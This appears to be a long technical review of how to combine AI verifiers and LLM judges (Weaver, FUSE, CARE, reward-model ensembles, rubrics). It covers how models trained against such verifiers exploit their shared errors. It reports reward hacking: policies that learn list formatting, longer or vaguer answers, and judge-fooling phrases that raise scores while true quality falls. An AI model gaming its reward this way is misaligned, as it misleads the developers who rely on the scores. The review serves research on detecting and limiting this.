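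Logistic regression can also use continuous scores without converting them to yes-or-no votes. In a comparison by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, it did 3 to 6 points better with the scores than with votes. Weaver loses the extra detail in the scores because its estimation method requires votes.

### How Weaver estimates accuracy from agreement

Weaver uses weak supervision, a family of statistical methods for combining unreliable sources of labels. It first converts every score into a vote to accept or reject, using thresholds set on a small labelled sample. It then measures how often each pair of verifiers accepts the same answer.

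Let p be the share of answers that are correct, tᵢ the share of correct answers that verifier i accepts, and fᵢ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the verifiers err independently,

P(i and j both accept) = p tᵢ tⱼ + (1 − p) fᵢ fⱼ

P(i accepts) = p tᵢ + (1 − p) fᵢ

Weaver calculates the left-hand sides from the votes and gets p from the labelled sample. With 33 verifiers, there are 561 equations of these two kinds and 66 unknown rates, and Weaver searches for the rates that best fit the equations.

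A small example shows why agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose that half the answers are correct and that each of three verifiers is as accurate on correct answers as on wrong ones. If verifiers i and j have accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ and agree on a share gᵢⱼ of the answers, the equations reduce to

2gᵢⱼ − 1 = (2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1)

Verifiers A and B agree on 66% of the answers, A and C also agree on 66%, and B and C agree on 58%. The left-hand side is 0.32 for each pair that includes A and 0.16 for B and C. Multiplying the two equations that include A and dividing by the other gives

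(2a_A − 1)² = 0.32 × 0.32 / 0.16 = 0.64

so 2a_A − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. Dividing 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.4 for B and for C, so each of them is right 70% of the time. No answer key was necessary. A stands out because B and C each agree with it more often than they agree with each other.

Weaver then turns the votes on each answer into a probability with Bayes' rule. Suppose only A accepts one answer, and only B and C accept another. A's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and B's and C's are 7 to 3, so the odds that the first answer is correct are

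9 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1.65

The answer that A accepts has a 62% probability of being correct, and the answer that B and C accept has a 38% probability. A majority vote would choose the second answer, while Weaver would choose the first.

The same agreement rates would arise if A were right 10% of the time and B and C 30%. Agreement alone can't rule this out, so Weaver has to assume that most verifiers do better than chance. This is another reason to discard the weak ones first.

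Weaver, as described, needs labels on about 1% of the data, which is 5 to 10 questions. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the number of labels used to estimate p, the average was about 84% with 1% of the labels and about 87% with 5%, and more labels did not raise it further. Five questions are apparently too few to estimate p well, even though it is a single number.

The researchers also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, since many verifiers are accurate only on easy ones. With answers from an 8-billion-parameter model, separate weights and a search for better thresholds together raised the average from 70.0% to 74.8%. With the 70-billion-parameter model, splitting the questions into five groups lowered it from 85.8% to 79.3%. The researchers used the correct answers to decide which questions were hard, so a developer without those answers would probably see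 a smaller gain and possibly a larger loss.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

Weaver's equations assume that any two verifiers' votes are independent once you know whether the answer is correct. LLM judges clearly violate this assumption. Lee and colleagues found that Weaver's own verifiers do too, with large positive and negative correlations between some of the reward models even when correct and wrong answers are considered separately.

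In the example, suppose that B and C still have 70% accuracy but their errors have a correlation of 0.4, which is about the level in the large panel studies. B and C then agree on 75% of the answers instead of 58%, and the same calculation gives very different estimates:

| Verifier | True accuracy | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 73% |
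| B | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 85% |

The calculation counts the extra agreement between B and C as evidence of accuracy, so it ranks A, the best verifier, as the worst. An answer that only A accepts has a 73% chance of being correct, but the chance calculated from the estimated accuracies is 7%.

Even knowing each verifier's true accuracy isn't enough if the rule for combining votes assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent. Suppose half the answers are correct. One verifier, with 80% accuracy, accepts an answer, and four identical copies of a verifier with 70% accuracy reject it. Multiplying the odds for all five votes gives a 12% chance that the answer is correct. But the four copies provide only one vote's worth of information, so the right figure is 63%.

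Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that a rule that assumes judges are independent can keep getting a constant share of labels wrong however many judges are added, even when every judge beats chance. A rule that models the dependence approaches perfect accuracy in the same cases. In these cases, the judges agree more strongly with each other under one true label than under the other, so the strength of their agreement is evidence about which label is true. If the dependence is the same under both labels, a weighted vote is still the best rule, but its weights have to account for the correlations.

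The damage also appears in real panels. The best-known label-free method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, alternates between guessing the correct labels and estimating each judge's error rates from those guesses. It assumes that the judges' errors are independent. Kohli found that, on the main task with nine judges, this method was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Weighting by the correlations between judges was unstable, closing 20.6% of the gap to a panel with independent errors on RewardBench but doing worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

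Weighting could do little for that panel because its judges were about equally accurate. Weaver's verifiers differ much more in accuracy. But on Weaver's data, Lee and colleagues found that the 1979 method and two other label-free methods chose correct answers less often than the unweighted average on all five datasets with the larger models. Weighting is worthwhile when verifiers are unequal, but badly estimated weights can perform worse than equal weights.

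### How FUSE tests for shared errors

Lee and colleagues' method, FUSE, needs no labels and checks for violations of independence. It builds on a 2015 method by Jaffe and colleagues, called spectral because it recovers the verifiers' accuracies from the structure of their covariances.

Pairs of votes do not reveal what share of the answers is correct, which is why Weaver needs labels. Groups of three do. Write each vote as +1 or −1, let Σᵢⱼ be the covariance between the votes of verifiers i and j, and let Tᵢⱼₖ be the average product of three verifiers' deviations from their mean votes. If the errors in every group of three verifiers are independent, then

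Tᵢⱼₖ / Σᵢⱼ = −2b(2πₖ − 1)

where πₖ is the balanced accuracy of verifier k and b is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The right-hand side depends on k but not on i or j. For any verifier k, every pair of other verifiers should therefore give the same ratio. If A and B give 0.3 while A and C give 0.1, and the difference is too large to be sampling noise, some of the verifiers must share errors.

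FUSE measures how much these ratios vary and uses the total as its measure of dependence. A high value shows that the assumption is false, although a low value does not prove that it is true. The method then proceeds as follows:

1. It converts each verifier's scores into votes and adjusts the thresholds to make the measure of dependence as small as possible. Two reward models that both overrate long answers, for example, might share fewer errors at a stricter threshold.
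2. From the covariances of the votes, it estimates the share of correct answers and how often each verifier accepts correct ones and rejects wrong ones. It drops verifiers with an estimated balanced accuracy below 50%.
3. For every group of three verifiers, it calculates the probability that an answer is correct, and it averages these probabilities over all the groups. With 33 verifiers, there are 5,456 groups.
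4. It fits a logistic regression to the original scores, using the averaged probabilities in place of labels, and selects the answer with the highest predicted probability.

FUSE limits the harm from duplicate verifiers by averaging over groups of three, so it never multiplies more than three votes at once. Weaver and the 2015 method multiply the evidence from all the votes, so a block of similar verifiers can produce near-certainty. FUSE can also run on the answers to a single question, which lets the weights change when a verifier is good at mathematics but poor at chemistry.

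### FUSE and Weaver compared

Lee and colleagues tested these methods on Weaver's data, with 100 answers to each question from a 70-billion-parameter model or an 8-billion-parameter one. The table shows averages over five datasets. (GPQA Diamond is a subset of GPQA, so its questions count twice.)

| Method | Questions with labels | 70B answers | 8B answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | None | 63.1% | 43.4% |
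| Most common answer | None | 67.6% | 52.3% |
| Naive ensemble | None | 77.9% | 60.1% |
| FUSE | None | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Weaver | 5% | 81.8% | 64.3% |
| Logistic regression | 5% | 82.7% | 60.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 5% | 79.4% | 59.9% |
| Perfect selection | All | 88.6% | 96.9% |

FUSE matched Weaver without using any labels. Each beat the other in five of the ten combinations of dataset and model, and FUSE beat the naive ensemble in all ten. The 2015 spectral method did worse than the naive ensemble in seven of the ten, so FUSE's changes to it are essential. Logistic regression was slightly ahead on answers from the larger model but gained almost nothing on those from the smaller one.

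No method came close to perfect selection on the smaller model's answers, even though a correct answer was nearly always available. Better weights recovered about 4 of the 37 points between the naive ensemble and perfect selection. Closing most of the remaining gap probably requires better verifiers.

Weaver's weights also carried over poorly between subjects. Lee and colleagues mixed 100 questions from each dataset and labelled 5 from each. On the larger model's answers, Weaver used one set of weights for every subject and scored 78.3%, compared with 79.4% for the unweighted naive ensemble and 81.8% for FUSE. When the labels came only from GPQA, Weaver again did worse than the naive ensemble, and the gap was largest on the smaller model's answers, at 5.8 points.

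The gains nearly vanished on a much harder test. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 50 answers to each of 649 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and seven models verified them. A random answer was correct 52.1% of the time, the naive ensemble's choice 51.4%, Weaver's 51.2% and FUSE's 54.3%. The test included only questions with at least one correct answer among the 50, so perfect selection would have scored 100%. FUSE gained about 2 of a possible 48 points, and with only 649 questions, even that could be partly luck.

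On 123 modified problems from International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, plain averaging and FUSE both selected a correct answer 63.8% of the time, ahead of Weaver (62.1%), logistic regression (60.2%) and the best single verifier (59.7%). The lead over Weaver is only about two problems. The nine verifiers were nearly equal in quality, most of them only slightly better than chance, and their errors had low, fairly uniform correlations. Under those conditions, equal weights are close to ideal, and estimating weights can only add noise.

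### Separating quality from shared bias

FUSE tries to reduce shared errors before it estimates anything. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead models them as part of the scores. It assumes that a judge's score reflects both the true quality of a response and confounders, which are other features, such as length or formatting, that sway many judges at once.

CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores. An entry shows how closely two judges' scores move together after accounting for all the other judges. CARE splits this inverse matrix into two parts. One has few non-zero entries and captures direct links between particular judges. The other captures a few hidden factors that affect many judges. CARE assumes that the strongest of these factors is quality, and it weights each judge by how strongly that judge's scores depend on it.

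This version, CARE-SVD, is for numerical ratings. CARE-Tensor, which is for verdicts with two options, sorts the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups and, like FUSE, uses how sets of three scores vary together.

Zhao and colleagues tested both with 11 to 20 small open models as judges. On six datasets with numerical ratings, CARE-SVD had the lowest error every time, between 5% and 33% lower than plain averaging. (The paper's headline reduction of 26.8% compares it with a majority vote, which is a poor way to combine numerical ratings.) The results on two-option tasks were less consistent:

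| Dataset | Plain average | Best other method | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 55.1% | 55.0% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| CivilComments (toxicity) | 69.0% | 73.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| PKU, better response | 72.6% | 73.4% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| PKU, safer response | 71.7% | 73.5% | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| SHP | 63.4% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summarize | 68.3% | 71.8% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

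CARE-Tensor beat plain averaging on all six datasets, by 1 to 13 points. CARE-SVD did worse than averaging on three of them and was only slightly better than chance on SHP. The paper reports the best accuracy for CARE on five of the six datasets, but this counts whichever version did better on each. A developer without labels couldn't tell which version that would be, so CARE-Tensor is the better choice for tasks of this kind.

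The hidden factors can also show what is misleading the judges. On a set of peer reviews, one factor had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. In another test, the researchers gave judges wrong answers built around short phrases or symbols that tend to fool them. A majority vote accepted 67% of the answers using "Thought process:", while CARE-Tensor accepted none. But for four of the six phrases and symbols, CARE-Tensor still accepted between 37% and 50% of the wrong answers.

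### When most verifiers are wrong together

The label-free methods all rely on the majority of verifiers to tell accuracy from mere agreement. Weaver and FUSE assume that most verifiers do better than chance. CARE assumes that quality is the strongest influence on the scores. If most judges overrate long answers, and length affects their scores more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the most biased judges.

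These assumptions may hold on average but fail on particular questions. When a wrong answer is convincing enough that most verifiers accept it, the few that reject it look unreliable. A method that estimates weights separately for each question, as FUSE can, then gives those few less weight on a question they judged correctly. If every verifier accepts the wrong answer and rejects the correct one, no positive weights can make the correct answer score higher.

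Labels are the only dependable protection. For CARE, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify which hidden factor represents quality. More generally, a developer can label a few dozen questions and use them to compare the weighted ensemble with the unweighted average and the best single verifier. If the weighted ensemble isn't clearly better, the unweighted average is the safer choice because it doesn't rely on estimated weights, which may be wrong.

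### Distilling the ensemble into a small model

Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single small model on Weaver's output, an approach known as distillation. They gave ModernBERT-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters, the question and an answer together and trained it to predict Weaver's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. Training needed no correct labels beyond those Weaver uses.

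The distilled model kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and runs on one graphics processor. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in computation, but it also gives figures of 35.35 exaFLOPs per question for the ensemble and 1.01 for the distilled model (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), a reduction of only 97%. The 1.01 figure probably includes generating the 100 answers, since the distilled model added just 0.57% to the computation used for generation. The reduction would then be 97% for the whole system and 99.97% for verification alone.

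This accuracy depends on a lot of training data from the same task:

| Share of the dataset used in training | Distilled Weaver, average over four datasets |
|---|---|
| 5% | 68.4% |
| 10% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 75.3% |
| 50% | 81.5% |
| 80% | 86.0% |
| Full ensemble, no distillation | 87.9% |

With 5% of the data, the distilled model was no better than taking the first answer. With 10%, it was slightly worse than taking the most common answer, which needs no verifier. A developer would have to run the full ensemble on most of a dataset before the small model could replace it, so distillation is worthwhile only if many more questions of the same kind will follow.

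The quality of the ensemble still mattered after distillation. A small model trained on the unweighted average of the verifiers reached 82.5% with 80% of the data, 3.5 points lower than a model trained on Weaver's output.

A model of this size probably can't solve graduate-level science problems, yet it scored 71.8% on GPQA after training on 80% of the data. It must rely largely on features in the answers that correlated with high Weaver scores on that dataset, and those features may not predict correctness elsewhere. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about any fixed distilled model when the questions change. Changing the model that writes the answers could cause the same problem, so the developer would need to check the small verifier against fresh labels after either change.

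## What changes when a model is trained against the verifier

A verifier that makes few mistakes on a test set can be a bad target to optimise. Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both favour high-scoring responses, including those the verifier overrates, so a rare systematic error can determine most of the results. An ensemble whose members make different errors delays this, but a model can still exploit any error that all the members share.

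### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 10% of a model's responses are correct, and the verifier scores them 9. Another 89.9% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 1. The remaining 0.1% are wrong in a way that fools the verifier, and they score 10. On a random sample, the verifier misjudges only one response in a thousand. The table shows the results of using it for best-of-N selection.

| Responses sampled | Average score of the selected response | Selected response is correct |
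|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 10.0% |
| 10 | 6.3 | 64.5% |
| 100 | 9.1 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 36.8% |
| 5,000 | 10.0 | 0.7% |

The two columns rise together up to about 100 responses. After that, the score keeps rising while the success rate collapses. This is called overoptimisation. The verifier's score is only a proxy for quality, and beyond some point, raising it further makes the true quality worse. Researchers usually plot this as two curves, one for the proxy score and one for the rating of a much better "gold" judge.

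Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so the share of its responses that fool the verifier stays at one in a thousand. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so responses that fool the verifier can become typical. A fixed test set can't show this change because its responses come from before the training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether training would exploit that judge.

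The verifier's errors matter most among the responses it scores highest. Ranking the best responses wrongly can ruin the training, while confusing poor responses with terrible ones does little harm. This is because training usually maximises the score minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/β). *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect when the original scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top-scoring tenth of responses grows to 15% of the trained model's output with β = 1, 63% with β = 0.1, and 86% with β = 0.05.

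### The first ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. They used a set-up from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement and smaller "proxy" models learn from its labels. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the scoring component's starting values and the order of the data.

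They combined the five scores R₁ to R₅ for a response in three ways:

mean: R̄ = (R₁ + … + R₅) / 5

worst case: the lowest of R₁ to R₅

uncertainty-weighted: R̄ − λ × (variance of R₁ to R₅)

The last two are conservative, because they lower the reward when the reward models disagree. An invented example with λ = 0.5 shows the difference:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
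|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Bad, one model overrates it | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Bad, all models overrate it | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second response above the good one because of a single inflated score, but the conservative rules don't. All three rules rank the last response highest.

In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses, the conservative rules showed no overoptimisation. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators, the gain rose to about 75%, but averaging the ensemble's scores now led to overoptimisation.

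The ensembles worked less well under reinforcement learning. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), then the standard algorithm for this kind of training, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which kept the model being trained so close to its starting point that it improved much less.

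These results are encouraging, but the set-up was favourable. The labels came from the same gold model that later measured quality, and the added label errors were random. Human preference data can contain systematic biases, such as favouring long answers, and every reward model trained on the data would learn them.

### What "differently trained" has to mean

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. Their experiment is also the clearest test of how much ensemble members need to differ, because it changes one stage of training at a time.

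A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which developers then fine-tune on preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they could build ensembles whose members all came from the same pretrained model and ensembles whose members came from different ones.

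On ordinary test data, the 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points at a given size. But when choosing the best of 16 summaries or chat responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. When one model picked a response, models with the same pretraining seed also tended to overrate it, while models with other seeds gave it much lower scores.

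The table shows how often the selected summary beat one from the original model when the largest reward models chose by mean score:

| Verifier | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

A separate model was trained with reinforcement learning at each of several strengths of the KL penalty. With a single reward model, or an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, weakening the penalty often raised the reward but lowered the score from the evaluator, a larger T5 model. When the members had different pretraining seeds, this happened only with the smallest reward models. The evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it probably shared some of their errors. A separate judge, PaLM 2, detected more exploitation.

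Models could still exploit both kinds of ensemble. After training for helpfulness, roughly half of the answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries, and training for factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so the conservative rules had no disagreement to penalise. Averaging the members' scores usually worked as well as the conservative rules, and using the lowest score was generally worse.

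Ensemble members therefore need to differ in more than their weights. A new fine-tuning seed changes the weights but apparently keeps many of the pretrained features that the model later wrongly rewards. A new pretraining seed replaces those features, but the models still share an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the preference data. Models from different developers would differ in more of these respects, and a team can download them instead of pretraining its own. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test such ensembles. If the bias is in the preference data, the models also need different preference data.

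Selection makes shared errors costlier as the number of candidates grows. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when an ensemble picks the best of K responses from a fixed model, it overrates its choice on average by at most

√(2v ln K)

Here v is roughly the variance of the ensemble's average error across responses to the same question. The bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of one point, the bound for the best of 32 responses is 2.6 points with one judge and 1.2 points with five independent judges. If the five judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, the bound is 1.9 points, and adding more such judges cannot lower it below 1.7.

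Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's own scores can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates a response by two points, the scores are identical to those for a response that really is two points better. Detecting the error takes outside information, such as a known answer or a human rating.

In a small test with real verifiers, five verifiers scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of all 120 problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single verifier. None of the conservative or weighted rules for combining scores was clearly better than the mean.

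### Cheaper ensembles

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) instead puts three small scoring heads on one shared model and uses the lowest score. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked about as well as three separate reward models and took less memory and training time. But the three separate models all came from the same pretrained model, so the result suggests only that heads can replace an ensemble of models fine-tuned with different random seeds. They probably can't replace models with different pretraining.

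WARM, a 2024 method from Ramé and colleagues, averages the weights of several reward models into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this work covers only models that share their pretraining. Averaging weights generally requires a common starting point, so the method can't combine models from different families.

### Training with rubrics

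Many developers now use an LLM judge with a rubric as the reward for open-ended tasks such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples several responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

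Rubrics do not prevent overoptimisation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on a separate medical benchmark. The scores from both judges rose at first, but Claude's scores for the model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores for the model fell 22 points from their peak.

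The gap between the judges' scores is weak evidence, because one judge may simply be stricter. The curves' opposite directions are much better evidence, since a constant difference in strictness can't make one fall while the other rises. Developers use the weaker judge because it has to grade every response at every step, and Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token.

A better training judge helps a lot. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. On the medical data, GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92%. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured how many all three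 panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted responses that met only part of a criterion or only touched on the right topic. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of a general weakness in rubric grading rather than a flaw in one model. But both judges come from OpenAI, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether a judge from another company would make the same mistakes.

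Stopping early avoids some of the damage, but the training judge's score can't show when to stop, because it was highest at or near the end of every run. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require another judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probability the model assigned to those responses without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric. Within each run, this signal correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of that score's peak.

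### Does refining the rubric delay exploitation?

Even a perfect judge can't make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel judges compare medical responses from the original model with those from the model trained against GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

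The likely cause is that 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was true or on leaving something out. Adding judges would not help here, because they would all apply the same incomplete rubric, just as the reward models in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues all learned from the same preference data.

Better criteria delay the decline. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then improve it by comparing two strong responses and adding whatever distinguished them. Repeating this with several pairs made the rubric better at separating excellent responses from good ones. The table shows results for health questions, with Qwen3-8B-Base as the model being trained.

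| Rubric | Correct order, strong responses | Correct order, weaker responses | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined on one pair of good responses | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent responses | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined on four varied pairs of excellent responses | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

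(The win rate is against Qwen3-8B. The figures for correct order count ties as errors, so they can fall below 50% even if the rubric is better than guessing.)

In longer training runs, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. Models trained with the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so the win rates probably overstate the method's benefit, although scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, showed the same trend.

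Refining a rubric helps more when a model is trained against it than most prompt refinement does on a fixed test, partly because the added criteria target the top-scoring responses, where training is most sensitive to errors. Developers can also do some of this refinement during training. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes DR Tulu, a system that adds criteria to counter new exploits as they appear. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs rubrics before training starts, so developers could use both methods.

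Another option, which needs no extra calls to the judge, is to stop the model from relying on any one criterion. Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. They dropped the same criteria for every response to a prompt so that the scores stayed comparable. With half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical benchmark and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science one. Peak scores hardly changed on the medical benchmark and rose about two points on the science one. Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science benchmark, the score fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 when all criteria were kept.

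### Does adding judges from other families?

The most direct test is Rentschler and Roberts's *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "yes" when asked whether the model's answer was correct. When the model evaluated its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising.

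Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the reward over four evaluators: the model itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. Averaging log probabilities is already fairly conservative. If three evaluators give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.001, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.16. The trained model must therefore have found wrong answers that most of the evaluators accepted, and Rentschler and Roberts saw this in its outputs.

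Giving the evaluator known answers worked much better than adding evaluators. Providing the correct answers to 1% of the training problems prevented most of the collapse, and with 10%, accuracy stayed stable. These were small models, and stronger judges might take longer to fail. But the result is consistent with the proof that a panel's scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

A more promising approach uses a second judge to decide which scores to ignore. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rubrics and pairs of judges from different companies. They tried a plain average of the two judges' scores and an average weighted toward the judge whose probabilities over the possible ratings were more concentrated. They also tried leaving a response out of the training update when the judges disagreed strongly about it.

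| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 40.0 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 30.7 | 36.3 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disputed responses left out | 34.7 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted average | 33.0 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed responses left out | 36.4 | 41.2 |

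On HealthBench, averaging the two judges in each pair did worse than using the better judge alone. Leaving out disputed responses added about 4 points for the first pair and 3 for the second. The best combination beat the best of five single judges by 2.5 points on HealthBench. On GPQA Diamond, its lead over the best single judge, which scored 40.6, was not statistically significant.

The HealthBench gain is less certain than it looks, because the researchers chose the cut-off for disagreement on a subset of the same benchmark, and the results varied erratically with the cut-off. On that subset, the first pair scored 31.4 with no responses left out, 27.3 with 2% left out, 33.0 with 5% and 30.1 with 9%. It's hard to see why leaving out 2% would do harm and 5% would help, so training runs probably vary by several points for other reasons. The experiment also compares final scores, so it doesn't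 show whether exploitation started later.

When judges disagree about a response, worst-case scoring gives it the lower of their scores, so training tends to discourage it. Leaving the response out of training neither encourages nor discourages it. This is safer if the stricter judge is wrong, but if only one judge has noticed a dangerous error, the correct warning has no effect on training.

### What combining judges does to the training signal

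GRPO turns each score into an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages a response:

advantage = (score − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Only score differences within a group of responses affect training. If all the responses get the same score, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore assesses training judges partly by how often they give tied scores within a group. Averaging several scores reduces these ties, as it did on RewardBench 2.

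Averaging can also let the judge with the widest range of scores outweigh the others, as it can in best-of-N selection. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation doesn't prevent this, because it happens after the scores are combined, so the developer has to standardise each judge's scores within the group before averaging them. The worst-case rule is sensitive to differences in score level. If judge B always scored three points lower than judge A, the lowest score would nearly always be B's, and the ensemble would amount to a single judge. Reward models trained on comparisons have the same problem because their score levels are arbitrary. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with it by adding a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of each pair's scores close to zero.

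In *EvoLM* (2026), training against one judge produced a model that averaged 69.3% across a set of benchmarks, while training against five small judges, combined in five different ways, produced models that averaged 66.2% to 67.7%. The paper suggests that the added judges used the scoring scale differently and blurred the differences between responses. Some of the added judges, most of which had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, may also have been worse than the original one.

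Call noise affects training differently from best-of-N selection. In selection, a lucky score can determine which response the user gets. In training, as *Thomson* (2026) explains, noise makes the updates more variable but does not push the model in a consistent direction. Noise partly cancels out over many updates, whereas a systematic error pushes the model the same way each time. Querying the judge repeatedly can therefore make training steadier, but it doesn't stop the model from exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

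Noise does the most harm when the responses in a group are about equally good. Dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny random differences in score into full-sized advantages, so the model trains on noise. Calling the verifier a few more times on such a group can show whether the differences are real. If they aren't, the developer can leave the group out of the update.
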